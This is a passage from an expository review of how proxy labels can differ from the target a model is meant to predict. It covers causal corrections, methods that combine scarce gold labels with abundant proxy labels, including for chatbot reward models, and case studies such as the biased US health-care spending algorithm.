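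Tal sees no reason to think that anybody had miscounted the deaths. He argues that a patient's features influence the care they receive, and that both affect the outcome. An accurate prediction of the outcome from the features therefore includes the effect of the care that such patients usually get. Doctors deciding about care need to leave that effect out, because they want to know how patients would compare if all of them received the same care. The labels record what happened to patients whose care differed, so they can be complete, representative and correct, and still differ from the target. In some cases, a closer fit to the labels even indicates that the model is less accurate for the doctors' purpose.

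Suppose, using invented figures, that all pneumonia patients without asthma receive ordinary care and 10 percent of them die. Of those with asthma, 16 percent would die under ordinary care and 6 percent under intensive care. Four in five asthmatics go to intensive care, depending only on whether a bed is free. The recorded death rate for all asthmatics is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8 percent, so the model ranks them as safer than patients without asthma.

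Diagnosis raises the same difficulty. A model that screens for skin cancer usually learns from biopsy results, which are highly reliable. But Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data may contain too few of their early cancers. The model predicts what current practice would find in a patient, but the doctor wants to know what a timely and accurate examination would find.

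### Why Tal thinks better labels are not enough

Tal uses "target specification bias" for the gap between what labels should record and what decision makers want to know. He distinguishes it from faulty data entry, such as a clerk entering a positive test result as negative, and from failures of evidence, such as a test that misses a tumour. He uses "label bias" only for failures of evidence, a narrower meaning than usual.

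He also separates target specification bias from the use of ordinary proxy labels. Spending and illness are different kinds of quantity, and a developer who has used spending to stand for illness can look for a closer label. In the pneumonia case, the label and the target are both deaths, and they differ only in the conditions under which the deaths occur. The target is deaths when all patients are treated alike, which no hospital has ever done. Tal concludes that choosing a better label cannot completely solve the problem, because there are no records of events that did not happen.

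Tal's model for dealing with this problem is metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom, but atoms in a laboratory are always subject to gravity, magnetic fields and heat. Metrologists therefore treat every atomic clock as slightly wrong and estimate by how much. For example, they may vary the density of the caesium atoms in a clock and use theory to work out how fast it would tick at zero density. They include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal recommends that developers report the accuracy of medical models in the same way, relative to the target doctors have in mind.

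The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than "data cannot help", because varying the density of the atoms produces data. Tal claims that more records from the same hospital would not reveal the error about asthmatics, since the hospital's policy stays the same. He accepts that readable models and causal inference methods can help if people with medical knowledge interpret the results. He also says that decision makers are "typically" interested in what would happen under equal care, but he supports this with examples rather than a survey of decisions. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free next month needs a prediction under current policy, for which records of actual outcomes are the right labels.

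### Five sources of the gap

Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, that condenses the objection. Imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly, and ask what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of recorded deaths would still rank asthmatics as safe. To sort such concerns, they identify five sources of what they call target variable bias. All five can occur in a bank that trains a model on its past loans:

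- Outcome measurement error is the familiar systematic difference between label and target, here between default and creditworthiness.
- Intervention effects arise when past decisions changed the outcome. If the bank gave some struggling borrowers more time to pay, their records make them look safer than they would have been without help.
- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some decisions. The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.
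- Selection bias arises when the features of the applicants influenced past decisions. If loan officers rejected most applicants from one district, the data contain few borrowers from there, and the model will probably predict less well for them.
- Confounding arises when something missing from the data influenced both decision and outcome, such as an officer's impression of the applicant in an interview.

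Measurement error can affect any prediction. The other problems arise only if the decision affects the outcome, so a model that estimates the calories in a meal doesn't have them.

Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed methods for removing these biases, and each method depends on an assumption about how the data were produced. If some loan officers are more lenient than others, their borrowers' outcomes can be used to estimate how applicants rejected by stricter officers might have done. If a developer can obtain the officers' hidden information for past cases, the developer may be able to correct for confounding even though the finished model will not have that information. If several proxies for the same target have independent errors, researchers can estimate each proxy's error rate. Five of the reviewed methods treat the label and the target as equal, so they remove none of the five biases.

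The bank could get better data by lending to a random sample of all applicants. It would then learn how well the people it normally rejects repay, and neither the officers' preferences nor their hidden impressions would affect who was in the sample. The data would still record defaults rather than creditworthiness. New data can therefore correct part of the problem, provided the bank changes how it makes the lending decisions that produce them.

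### A causal test for biased proxies

Mhasawade and colleagues focus on measurement error that differs between groups, and use causal diagrams to define when a proxy is biased. If the target causes the label, as illness causes medical bills, the proxy is unbiased when people with the same illness have the same distribution of bills in every group. It is biased if group membership affects bills other than through illness, such as through access to care. If the label causes the target, the definition is reversed, so blood pressure would be an unbiased proxy for later strokes if people with the same blood pressure had the same risk of stroke in every group.

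They judge a model by whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. In simulations with 10,000 cases each, models trained on a biased proxy failed this test for the target, even when they passed it for the proxy. The researchers then used synthetic insurance data modelled on the data behind the US spending algorithm. A model that wasn't given race failed the test for both spending and the number of chronic conditions. Adding race nearly closed the gap between groups in spending at a given score but widened the gap in chronic conditions, another case in which an extra feature did harm under label bias.

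The method requires at least one unbiased proxy, and researchers cannot tell which one it is from the data alone. Mhasawade and colleagues relied on their knowledge of health care to treat chronic conditions as unbiased. Where the target causes the label, a model that fails the test against an unbiased proxy must also fail it against the target. Passing is weaker evidence, because noise in the proxy can hide a real difference. In the simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed the smaller gap. Still, a second label that is imperfect but unbiased can expose an error that no amount of data with the first label would reveal.

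### What experiments and causal assumptions can recover

Statisticians have a standard way to describe what would have happened. In the pneumonia example, each patient has two potential outcomes, one under ordinary care and one under intensive care, and the records contain only the one for the care that the patient received. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* sets out assumptions that allow an analyst to estimate the missing part. Each patient's recorded outcome must be the potential outcome for the care received, and must not depend on how the hospital treated other patients. There must be overlap, which means that patients with each combination of features had some chance of each kind of care. Finally, there must be no unmeasured confounding, so that among patients with the same features the choice of care is unrelated to how they would have fared. Under these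 assumptions,

average outcome if everyone with features x had ordinary care = recorded average among those with features x who had it

In the invented hospital, the choice of care depended only on whether a bed was free. An analyst who also has a record of each patient's care can therefore find the correct death rate, 16 percent, from the asthmatics who received ordinary care. The death labels are unchanged, but one more column of data is enough to correct the model.

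Suppose instead that doctors kept only the mildest fifth of asthmatics in ordinary care, and that 4 percent of these patients died. The same calculation would give 4 percent, which is further from the truth than the original 8 percent. Recording how ill each patient was would remove the confounding, but overlap would still fail because no severely ill asthmatic received ordinary care. The records therefore cannot show how severely ill asthmatics would have fared in ordinary care.

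A randomised trial solves both problems, because chance decides who receives which care. With 400 asthmatics in ordinary care, the estimate of 16 percent would typically be off by about two percentage points. In this hospital, a few hundred cases from a trial would be more useful than any number of ordinary records. But as Tal notes, equal treatment would mean withholding special care from asthmatics with pneumonia, which may be unethical. Experiments are easier to justify where nobody knows which treatment is better. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which using data to advise students raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points.

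The claim that data cannot help is therefore wrong in general, but it holds for records that an organisation collects passively while its policy stays the same, unless those records happen to satisfy the causal assumptions. Experiments can show how another policy would affect the recorded outcome, but they cannot fix a poor choice of outcome. For example, a trial that measured medical bills would show how care affects bills, not how it affects health.

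Users must also decide which "what would happen" quantity they need. In the invented figures, intensive care lowers an asthmatic's risk of death from 16 to 6 percent. Another patient, with advanced lung disease, might have a risk of 40 percent under ordinary care and 38 percent under intensive care. The second patient ranks first by risk under equal ordinary care, which is Tal's target, but the asthmatic ranks first by benefit. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, there are good reasons for either choice, since some institutions want to help those in greatest need and others those who would gain most. A trial can provide the figures for both rankings.

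A similar limit applies to measuring social concepts in text. Researchers often turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model, and treat the distance between two embeddings as a measure of, say, novelty. But a large distance may only mean that the documents are about different topics. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that, under certain conditions, unlabelled text cannot distinguish novelty from topic. Suppose every document has two hidden properties, novelty and topic, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Plotted on these two axes, the documents form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. An axis that mixes novelty and topic therefore fits the documents exactly as well as an axis for novelty alone, however many documents there are.

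The proof assumes training without labels and a perfectly round cloud, so it does not rule out learning novelty from documents that experts have rated. The paper's own remedy is more like an experiment. A language model rewrites each document to remove its claims to novelty while keeping its topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten version's score from the original's. This comparison provides information that the original documents lacked, but only if the rewriting changes nothing except novelty.

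### Targets without a correct label

All these remedies assume that users agree on the target. Jacobs and Wallach point out that some constructs are essentially contested, meaning that people understand them in several, possibly conflicting, ways. Fairness is their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes another in the rules for allocating housing vouchers, which mix traditional ideas about who deserves help with local ties and health needs. No follow-up study could record which applicant had the strongest claim, because that depends on how much weight each consideration should have.

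Even without a gold label at the outset, a measure can become better than the standard it was first checked against, given enough evidence of different kinds and a theory that connects them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. People came to trust the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, but it proved far more consistent, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. People now use the thermometer to correct their sense of warmth.

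That route is available when people disagree about how to measure something but mean the same thing by it. But Jacobs and Wallach argue that in many disputes about fairness, the two sides use different formulas because they hold different values. They recommend that developers state which understanding of a contested construct they have adopted, so that the people affected can challenge it. Tal likewise calls for consultation when patients, doctors and insurers want different things from the same prediction. Asking more people to label cases would show how many hold each view, but it would not make the majority's view the correct target.

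## The intermediate case: a small set of labels for the real target

Many targets have a correct label, but it costs too much to collect for every case. A clinic can examine a few hundred patients thoroughly, but not a million. On the intermediate view, a few hundred may be enough, because the proxy labels already contain most of what a model needs and the correct labels are needed only to learn how proxy and target differ. In the invented clinic, the first group of patients spends 1,000 dollars per illness and the second group 700, so the difference is a single ratio. Examining a few dozen patients in each group would reveal that ratio, and dividing the second group's predicted bills by 0.7 would put all patients in the right order.

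Differences in real data are less tidy, and the methods for handling them vary mainly in what the analyst has to assume about them.

### Estimating the difference between proxy and target

Travel sites want to recommend hotels that customers will book, but they have far more data on clicks than on bookings. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) found in data from Expedia that a high price discourages booking much more than clicking. Nearly all the other features had almost the same relation to clicks as to bookings. A site that recommends whatever people are likely to click will therefore recommend hotels that are too expensive.

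Bastani's method uses linear models, which multiply each feature by a number, its coefficient, and add up the results. If β_proxy is the list of coefficients that best predicts clicks and β_gold the list that best predicts bookings, then

β_gold = β_proxy + δ

The central assumption is that δ is sparse, meaning that only a few coefficients differ. The analyst doesn't need to know which ones. The method first estimates β_proxy from the abundant clicks. It then looks for the coefficients β that minimise

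average squared error on the gold data + λ × sum of the absolute differences between β and the estimated β_proxy

The second term is a lasso penalty on departures from the click model, and λ sets its strength. The penalty removes departures that the gold data support only weakly and slightly shrinks the large ones.

Suppose an invented site has 200 unrelated features on a common scale. The coefficient of price is −0.1 for clicks and −0.7 for bookings, and every other feature has the same coefficient for both. Clicks are so numerous that the click model is practically exact, but bookings are few, so each coefficient estimated from them has a typical random error of 0.05. As a predictor of bookings, the click model has a total coefficient error of 0.6, all from price. A model trained only on bookings has a total error of about 8, because 200 small errors add up. Suppose the two-step method's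 penalty removes differences from the click model's coefficients that are smaller than 0.15 and shrinks larger ones by 0.15. The method then leaves almost all the other coefficients unchanged and moves price to about −0.55, for a total error of about 0.15.

Data scientists often average the two models instead. Moving a tenth of the way from the click model to the booking model would remove 0.06 of the error in price but add about 0.8 of random error elsewhere. Bastani proves that averaging can improve on the better of the two models by at most a constant factor, and that the same limit applies to training one model on both datasets with extra weight on the gold cases.

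The two-step method helps most when there are many features. If the number of features rises from 100 to 10,000, a model trained only on bookings needs 10,000 times as many bookings to keep the same total error. The two-step method needs at most about twice as many, as long as there are enough clicks and the same number of coefficients differ. The guarantee weakens as more coefficients differ, and the advantage disappears when most of them do.

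Bastani also applied the method to a small hospital that borrows a diabetes risk model from a larger one. Hospitals record some conditions differently. Some, for example, record obesity as a diagnosis more often than others for patients of similar weight and height. The small hospital needs only the larger one's coefficients, so it can use the method even where privacy rules prevent sharing patient records. Bastani reports significantly better predictions in both applications.

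### Correcting an average

Another method, prediction-powered inference, assumes nothing about the form of the difference. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, credit it to Angelopoulos and colleagues. It requires gold labels for a random sample of cases, along with the proxy labels for the same cases. For an average, the formula is

estimate = gold average in the sample + λ × (proxy average in the large dataset − proxy average in the sample)

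Here λ is a weight that the analyst chooses, often 1. If the sample and the large dataset come from the same population, the difference in brackets is zero on average no matter how biased the proxy is, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose a proxy label marks 30 percent of 100,000 patients as seriously ill. Doctors examine a random sample of 400 from the full 100,000 and find that 92, or 23 percent, are seriously ill. The proxy marks 124 of the same 400, or 31 percent. It overstates illness in the sample by 8 points, so with λ = 1 the estimate for the whole population is 30 − 8 = 22 percent.

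The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on the 400 people examined. If the proxy wrongly marked 40 of them as ill and missed 8 who were, the estimated overstatement is 8 points, with a standard error (typical random error) of 1.7 points. Chance variation in the 100,000 proxy labels adds almost nothing to this error, so collecting a million would barely reduce it. An estimate from the doctors' findings alone would have a standard error of 2.1 points, so adding the 100,000 proxy labels improves precision about as much as 200 more examinations would.

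The best weight for these figures, about 0.65, reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, and adding more proxy labels cannot reduce it further. Frankel and colleagues prove that every unbiased correction of this type has a lower limit like this unless gold and proxy labels are perfectly correlated. Halving the limit requires four times as many gold labels.

The formula also works for training if it averages losses instead of labels. Unlike the correction for known flip rates, it does not require the errors to follow any particular pattern.

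### Accepting some bias for more precision

When gold labels are very scarce, an unbiased correction may do more harm through its random error than the bias would have done. ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, therefore applies only part of the correction. If B is the size of the bias and V is the smallest variance that an unbiased correction can achieve, the best share of the correction to apply is

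a = B² / (B² + V)

In the example of the 400 patients, B is 8 points and V is about 2.2, so a is 0.97 and the correction is almost complete. If B were only 1 point and V stayed the same, a would be 0.31. In practice nobody knows B exactly, so the program estimates what it needs from the gold cases during training.

Frankel and colleagues developed the method for chatbots. Developers often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. To save money, they may have another language model make the choices, but such models tend to favour long or flattering answers. Frankel and colleagues treated the human choices as gold labels, even though those choices may also be biased.

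The main tests of ABC-Align used automatic labels created by flipping human choices at random. With human labels for 1 percent of the pairs and a fifth of the other labels flipped, a small reward model trained with ABC-Align agreed with people on 77 percent of new pairs, compared with 70 percent for an unbiased correction and 64 percent for human labels alone. But random flips average out anyway, so this result provides little evidence about systematic errors.

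Another test is more relevant because the automatic labels came from other reward models, whose mistakes are not random. For example, labels from the model based on Llama-3.2-1B differed from human labels mainly over style, such as length and formatting. The table shows the percentage of new pairs on which the trained model's choice matched people's when 5 percent of the training labels were human.

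| Source of automatic labels | Its agreement with people | Human labels only | Both kinds, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Adding poor automatic labels without a correction made the model worse than using the human labels alone. This never happened with either correction. In the last row, ABC-Align still gained 5 points, even though the automatic labels came from an untrained scorer that agrees with people half the time and so should carry almost no information about their preferences. Part of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from something other than correcting bias, such as steadier training.

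### Using gold labels to find accurate proxy labels

Gold labels can also show which proxy labels are worth learning from. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a theorem. In its setting, the target depends on one feature, and half the labels in a large pool are exactly right. Each of the others is too high by δ when a second, irrelevant feature is positive, and too low by δ when it is negative.

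In a linear model trained on the whole pool, the coefficient of the irrelevant feature approaches 0.4 × δ instead of zero as the pool grows. The factor is 0.4 because the feature follows a bell curve with an average size of about 0.8, and only half the labels contain the error. Training the model further on a small gold set of fixed size (fine-tuning) reduces the model's error but cannot remove it.

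The alternative is to train a model on every subset of a given size, smaller than half the pool, and keep the model with the smallest error on the gold set. Driss and colleagues prove that this model's error on new cases shrinks to zero as the pool grows, even if the gold set never has more than four cases. The number of accurate labels grows with the pool, so some subset always yields a better model than before. The gold set is used only to pick out a good model, which takes far fewer cases than training one. On average, the chosen model's squared error is at most twelve times that of a model trained only on accurate labels, and this bound also shrinks to zero.

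The theorem covers linear regression with bell-curve features, more features than records, and wrong labels that occur independently of the two main features. Checking every subset is also impossible in practice, since a pool of only 100 records has more than 10^28 subsets of 40. Driss and colleagues do not claim that their practical algorithm finds the best subset.

For proxy labels, the most important assumption is that many of the labels are exactly right. The invented clinic satisfies it because the first group's bills measure illness correctly. A model trained only on those bills would learn a figure of 1,000 dollars per illness, and would rank everyone correctly if it applied that figure to both groups. If the bills of both groups were distorted in different ways, there would be no accurate subset for the search to find.

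The practical algorithm gives each training example a weight. It repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's error on the gold set, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Driss and colleagues tested it on 155,577 choices by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. Their gold labels were comparisons of answers in science, mathematics and coding, made by qualified raters or by checking the answers. Weighting the examples this way reduced the reward model's loss on new comparisons of this kind from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave both answers even odds would have a loss of 0.693.

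In another test, they added 110,000 choices by the language model Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones. Gemini's choices matched people's 68 percent of the time. Without weights, the combination was no better than the human choices alone, but with weights it was better than either source alone. The gold set can still be too small for the number of adjustments. In one run with 3,000 gold comparisons, the first few changes to the weights improved predictions for new cases, but later ones only improved the fit to the gold set.

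Developers also have to decide whether to use gold labels for choosing weights or for training. Driss and colleagues got the best results at every budget by reserving 250 gold comparisons to choose the weights and training directly on the rest.

### No single best way to combine labels

The best way to combine the two kinds of label can depend on how users measure success. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) trained an early language model to detect toxic online comments. The training data included 46,232 human labels and 878,620 labels from neural networks that imitated human raters and exaggerated their biases about certain identity groups.

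Nanda and colleagues compared several methods, such as using only the human labels, pooling all the labels, giving the model each label's type, and correcting for flip rates. They also tried then fine-tuning each model on the human labels. The fine-tuned models were the most accurate, overall and within the identity groups. They scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one about 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 to 94.3 percent for human labels alone or simple pooling.

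The models ranked differently on another fairness measure, the percentage of the time that a harmless comment mentioning an identity group gets a higher toxicity score than one that does not. An unbiased model would score 50 percent. The model trained only on human labels came closest, but all the models scored between 67.7 and 68.2 percent, so the choice of method hardly affected this bias. This is possibly because the human labels were also biased, though less than the automatic ones, and no method can use them to remove a bias that both kinds share.

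The results were also sensitive to the accuracy of the automatic labels. When it rose from 95 to 95.5 percent, the benefit of fine-tuning over simple pooling fell from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying their rankings to other data.

### Modelling the measurement error

An analyst without gold labels can sometimes use knowledge of how the proxy labels were produced. In the diabetes model of Mikhaeil and colleagues, every person has an unobserved level of severity. A person has the disease if this level passes one threshold, and has a diagnosis only if it passes a higher one. The threshold for diagnosis is higher still for people without insurance. The researchers cannot infer these thresholds from diagnosis records, so they set them using published estimates that 16 percent of insured diabetics and 29 percent of uninsured diabetics have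 no diagnosis.

This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, with one layer for the true condition and another for how that condition leads to a recorded label. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a prior, which assigns probabilities to its possible values, and the program combines the priors with the data. If the analyst is unsure about the measurement process, the predictions become correspondingly uncertain.

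Because the survey also included blood sugar measurements, Mikhaeil and colleagues could check the results. Their model classified 86.2 percent of people correctly, compared with 85.8 percent for ordinary regression on diagnoses and 86.1 percent for regression on true disease status. The gain in accuracy is small, but the model's predicted risks came close to the true rates in both insurance groups, whereas ordinary regression had understated them. The model still relied indirectly on gold labels, because finding out how many cases doctors miss required blood tests.

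The analyst can then test how much a decision depends on the borrowed figures. Suppose 10 percent of uninsured people with certain features have a diagnosis. If doctors miss 29 percent of cases in this group, the true rate is 10 / 0.71, or about 14 percent. It would be 12.5 percent if they miss 20 percent, and about 17 percent if they miss 40 percent. A clinic that offers tests to everyone with a risk above 15 percent would offer them to this group only if doctors miss more than a third of cases.

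### When the gold set is missing, unrepresentative or too small

The same kind of test can show that the available knowledge is not enough. Mikhaeil and colleagues simulated arrests as a proxy for offending. In their model, heavier policing in a neighbourhood directly raises arrests by α. The neighbourhood is also associated with a difference of β in offending, and each unit of offending adds γ arrests. Arrest records can determine the sum α + βγ, but not its parts. If the sum is 0.3 and γ is 0.4, the same records are consistent with the neighbourhood having no relation to offending (β = 0, α = 0.3) and with offending explaining all the extra arrests (β = 0.75, α = 0).

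When Mikhaeil and colleagues deliberately used wrong values for β or γ, predictions became less accurate. A wrong β also made predictions systematically too high in some neighbourhoods and too low in others. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that predictions of crime from arrests always depend on prior assumptions about crime, because nobody can observe all offending. Contested concepts such as fairness have no agreed gold label.

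Gold labels can also come from unrepresentative cases. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues re-analysed data on the US algorithm that used spending to select patients for extra care. Among patients outside the care programme, 37 percent of those without high medical need had high costs, and 39 percent of those with high need had low costs. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 percent, probably because closer supervision led to more spending.

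Suppose 30 percent of enrolled patients and 30 percent of unenrolled patients have high need, but a hospital examines only the enrolled patients because they are easier to reach. Judging need by cost would classify 71 percent of enrolled patients as high need, which is 41 points too high. It would classify 44 percent of unenrolled patients as high need, so applying the same 41-point correction to them would give an estimate of 3 percent instead of 30. Examining more enrolled patients would make this estimate more precise but no more accurate. Examining a random sample of all patients would give the right overall average, but the hospital would still need enough gold labels from each group to estimate the two separately.

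Guerdan and colleagues propose using separate error rates for each treatment decision. Their method also reweights the patients who received a given treatment to resemble the whole population. In their experiments, models that corrected only for measurement error or only for the effects of treatment were considerably less reliable than models that corrected for both. The full correction requires the right error rates and assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome.

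Finally, the gold set may be too small to capture a complex difference between proxy and target. In the earlier example, 400 examinations were enough to correct one average. If the proxy's bias varied across 20 equally common combinations of age, sex and insurance, each correction would rest on only 20 examinations and have a standard error of about 7.5 points, nearly as large as the original bias of 8 points. Assuming that only a few features matter, as Bastani does, would greatly reduce the number of gold labels needed, but 400 cases may be too few to check that assumption.

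## Does changing the label fix the failure? Evidence from health care and criminal justice

Researchers had a chance to change only the label in the US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their spending. Companies rarely let outsiders see a model's features, label and scores, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined all three alongside patients' medical records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

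### Accurate predictions of spending

Health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. By industry estimates, they score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The programmes are expensive, so places would ideally go to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The manufacturer of this algorithm used total medical spending in the coming year as the label for need. The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

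The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

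Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more kidney failure. This happened because the score predicted cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list problems with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors as possible causes.

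To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this gap, the researchers simulated an algorithm without it. They compared a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they gave them the place. They repeated this until the two patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real model is unlikely to match this result, because the simulation used conditions recorded during the year the algorithm was predicting.

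### The same patients with a different label

The researchers then trained three models of their own on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same features and training method but different labels. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest, the table shows the percentage of all costs and conditions they accounted for and the percentage who were Black.

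| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

The models are fairly similar in how well they find expensive or sick patients, but the share of selected patients who are Black almost doubles from the top row to the bottom. A developer who compared the models only on total costs would have preferred the one that selected the fewest Black patients. The original algorithm was trained on national data, and training on the hospital's own costs did not help Black patients either.

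Obermeyer and colleagues next contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients, about 75 times as many as in the hospital's sample. The bias remained, and by one measure Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, features and training process but changed the label from future cost to an index combining health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

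Supporters of better data can cite this result as evidence, and Obermeyer and colleagues write that developers must change "the data we feed the algorithm", by which they mean the labels. But no one corrected bills or added patients to get this result, and the records of nearly four million patients showed the same bias as the hospital's records.

The 84 percent figure is probably too high, because it is based on counts of chronic conditions and the new label is itself partly a measure of health. A count of conditions is also a proxy, since it misses undiagnosed illness, as in the diabetes example. The new label also doesn't show who would benefit most from the programme. That requires comparing what would happen to people with and without it, as with the pneumonia patients.

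Human review did not make up for the wrong label. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given nearly the same share, 18.3 percent. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

### Reported pain instead of a radiologist's grade

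*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) changes the label in a different medical problem. Radiologists use X-rays to grade the severity of knee arthritis. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may miss painful damage.

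*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a neural network that researchers trained to predict, from a knee X-ray, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. All were aged 45 to 79 and had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. For each measure of severity, the researchers calculated how much pain still differed between racial groups among people with equally severe arthritis by that measure.

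According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted reported pain 61 percent better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain. In a hypothetical case where Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average and the radiologists' grade accounted for 1 point of that difference, the network's score would account for about 5.

Reported pain is in some ways a worse label than a radiologist's grade, since it varies with mood, sleep and other things unrelated to the knee. A network that sees only the X-ray cannot learn those influences, so they mostly act as random noise and average out. They would cause a systematic error only if the image also revealed something related to them, such as which group the patient belongs to. But if the grade leaves out a kind of damage, grading more carefully by the same rules will still leave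 it out every time. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the study as unusual because it aimed to remedy a health disparity, whereas most research on fairness looks for harm caused by algorithms.

The patients in the training data matter as well as the label. If some painful damage is common mainly in Black patients' knees, a network needs enough X-rays of those knees to learn to recognise it. But a diverse set of X-rays labelled with the radiologists' grades would only teach the network to reproduce those grades, so it would also miss any damage the radiologists miss. Comparing the network with the radiologists cannot show how much the label and the mix of patients each contributed. To separate them, researchers can train one network on the same patients with grades as labels, and another on pain reported by a less diverse group of patients.

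### Missing patients and wrong labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, varied under-representation and label bias separately in seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit, reoffending, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. To create under-representation, they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They also varied how well the features revealed group membership, by adding a feature that indicated it or removing those that indicated it most strongly. The test data kept all members of the group and their original labels.

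Under-representation led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Label bias did more damage, especially when the features revealed group membership.

What a model learns with unlimited data helps to explain this. In one of the datasets, which covers US incomes, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earned more than $50,000. Suppose that education, occupation and working hours predict income in the same way for both sexes. A model trained only on men would then be right about women too. If someone relabels half of the women's high incomes as low, a model that can tell the sexes apart will learn to predict too few high incomes for women, while one that cannot will spread the error over women and men with similar features.

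Leaving patients out of the training data does more harm when the relation between features and label differs between groups. Some skin conditions look different on dark skin, and a model trained only on examples from light skin cannot learn this. The comparison also depends on how much of each bias the researchers introduced, since nobody knows how often half of a group's favourable labels are wrong in practice. The original labels in the test data may also be biased, particularly those for reoffending.

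### When an extra feature does harm

Sometimes nobody can replace the label, so the developer can change only the features. As described earlier, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that an extra feature can make a model worse at predicting the target. Their theorem gives the exact size of the effect.

Let X be the features that the model already has and Z the extra one. The simple model predicts the average label given X, and the full model predicts the average label given X and Z. Both have unlimited data. Let Y be the label and Y* the target. Then

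error of the full model − error of the simple model = G − 2C

Both errors are average squared errors in predicting Y*. G is how much Z reduces the average squared error in predicting Y, and it is never negative. C is the covariance between the full model's prediction and Y* among cases with the same X, averaged over all cases. It is positive if, among cases with the same X, those with higher predictions from the full model tend to have higher values of Y*.

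The extra feature therefore hurts whenever C is less than half of G. If C is zero or negative, any improvement in predicting the label makes predictions of the target worse. When the full model's prediction rises or falls in a straight line with Z, this happens if Z has opposite relations to label and target among cases with the same X:

sign of average Cov(Y*, Z given X) = − sign of average Cov(Y, Z given X)

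A feature does harm if its relationships with the label and the target have opposite signs, but it can also do harm when the signs match. Suppose that, among cases with the same X, one more unit of Z goes with a change of c in the label and c* in the target. The extra error from using Z is then c(c − 2c*), multiplied by how much Z varies among those cases. If c and c* are both positive, the feature still does harm when c* is less than half of c, because the model relies on it too heavily.

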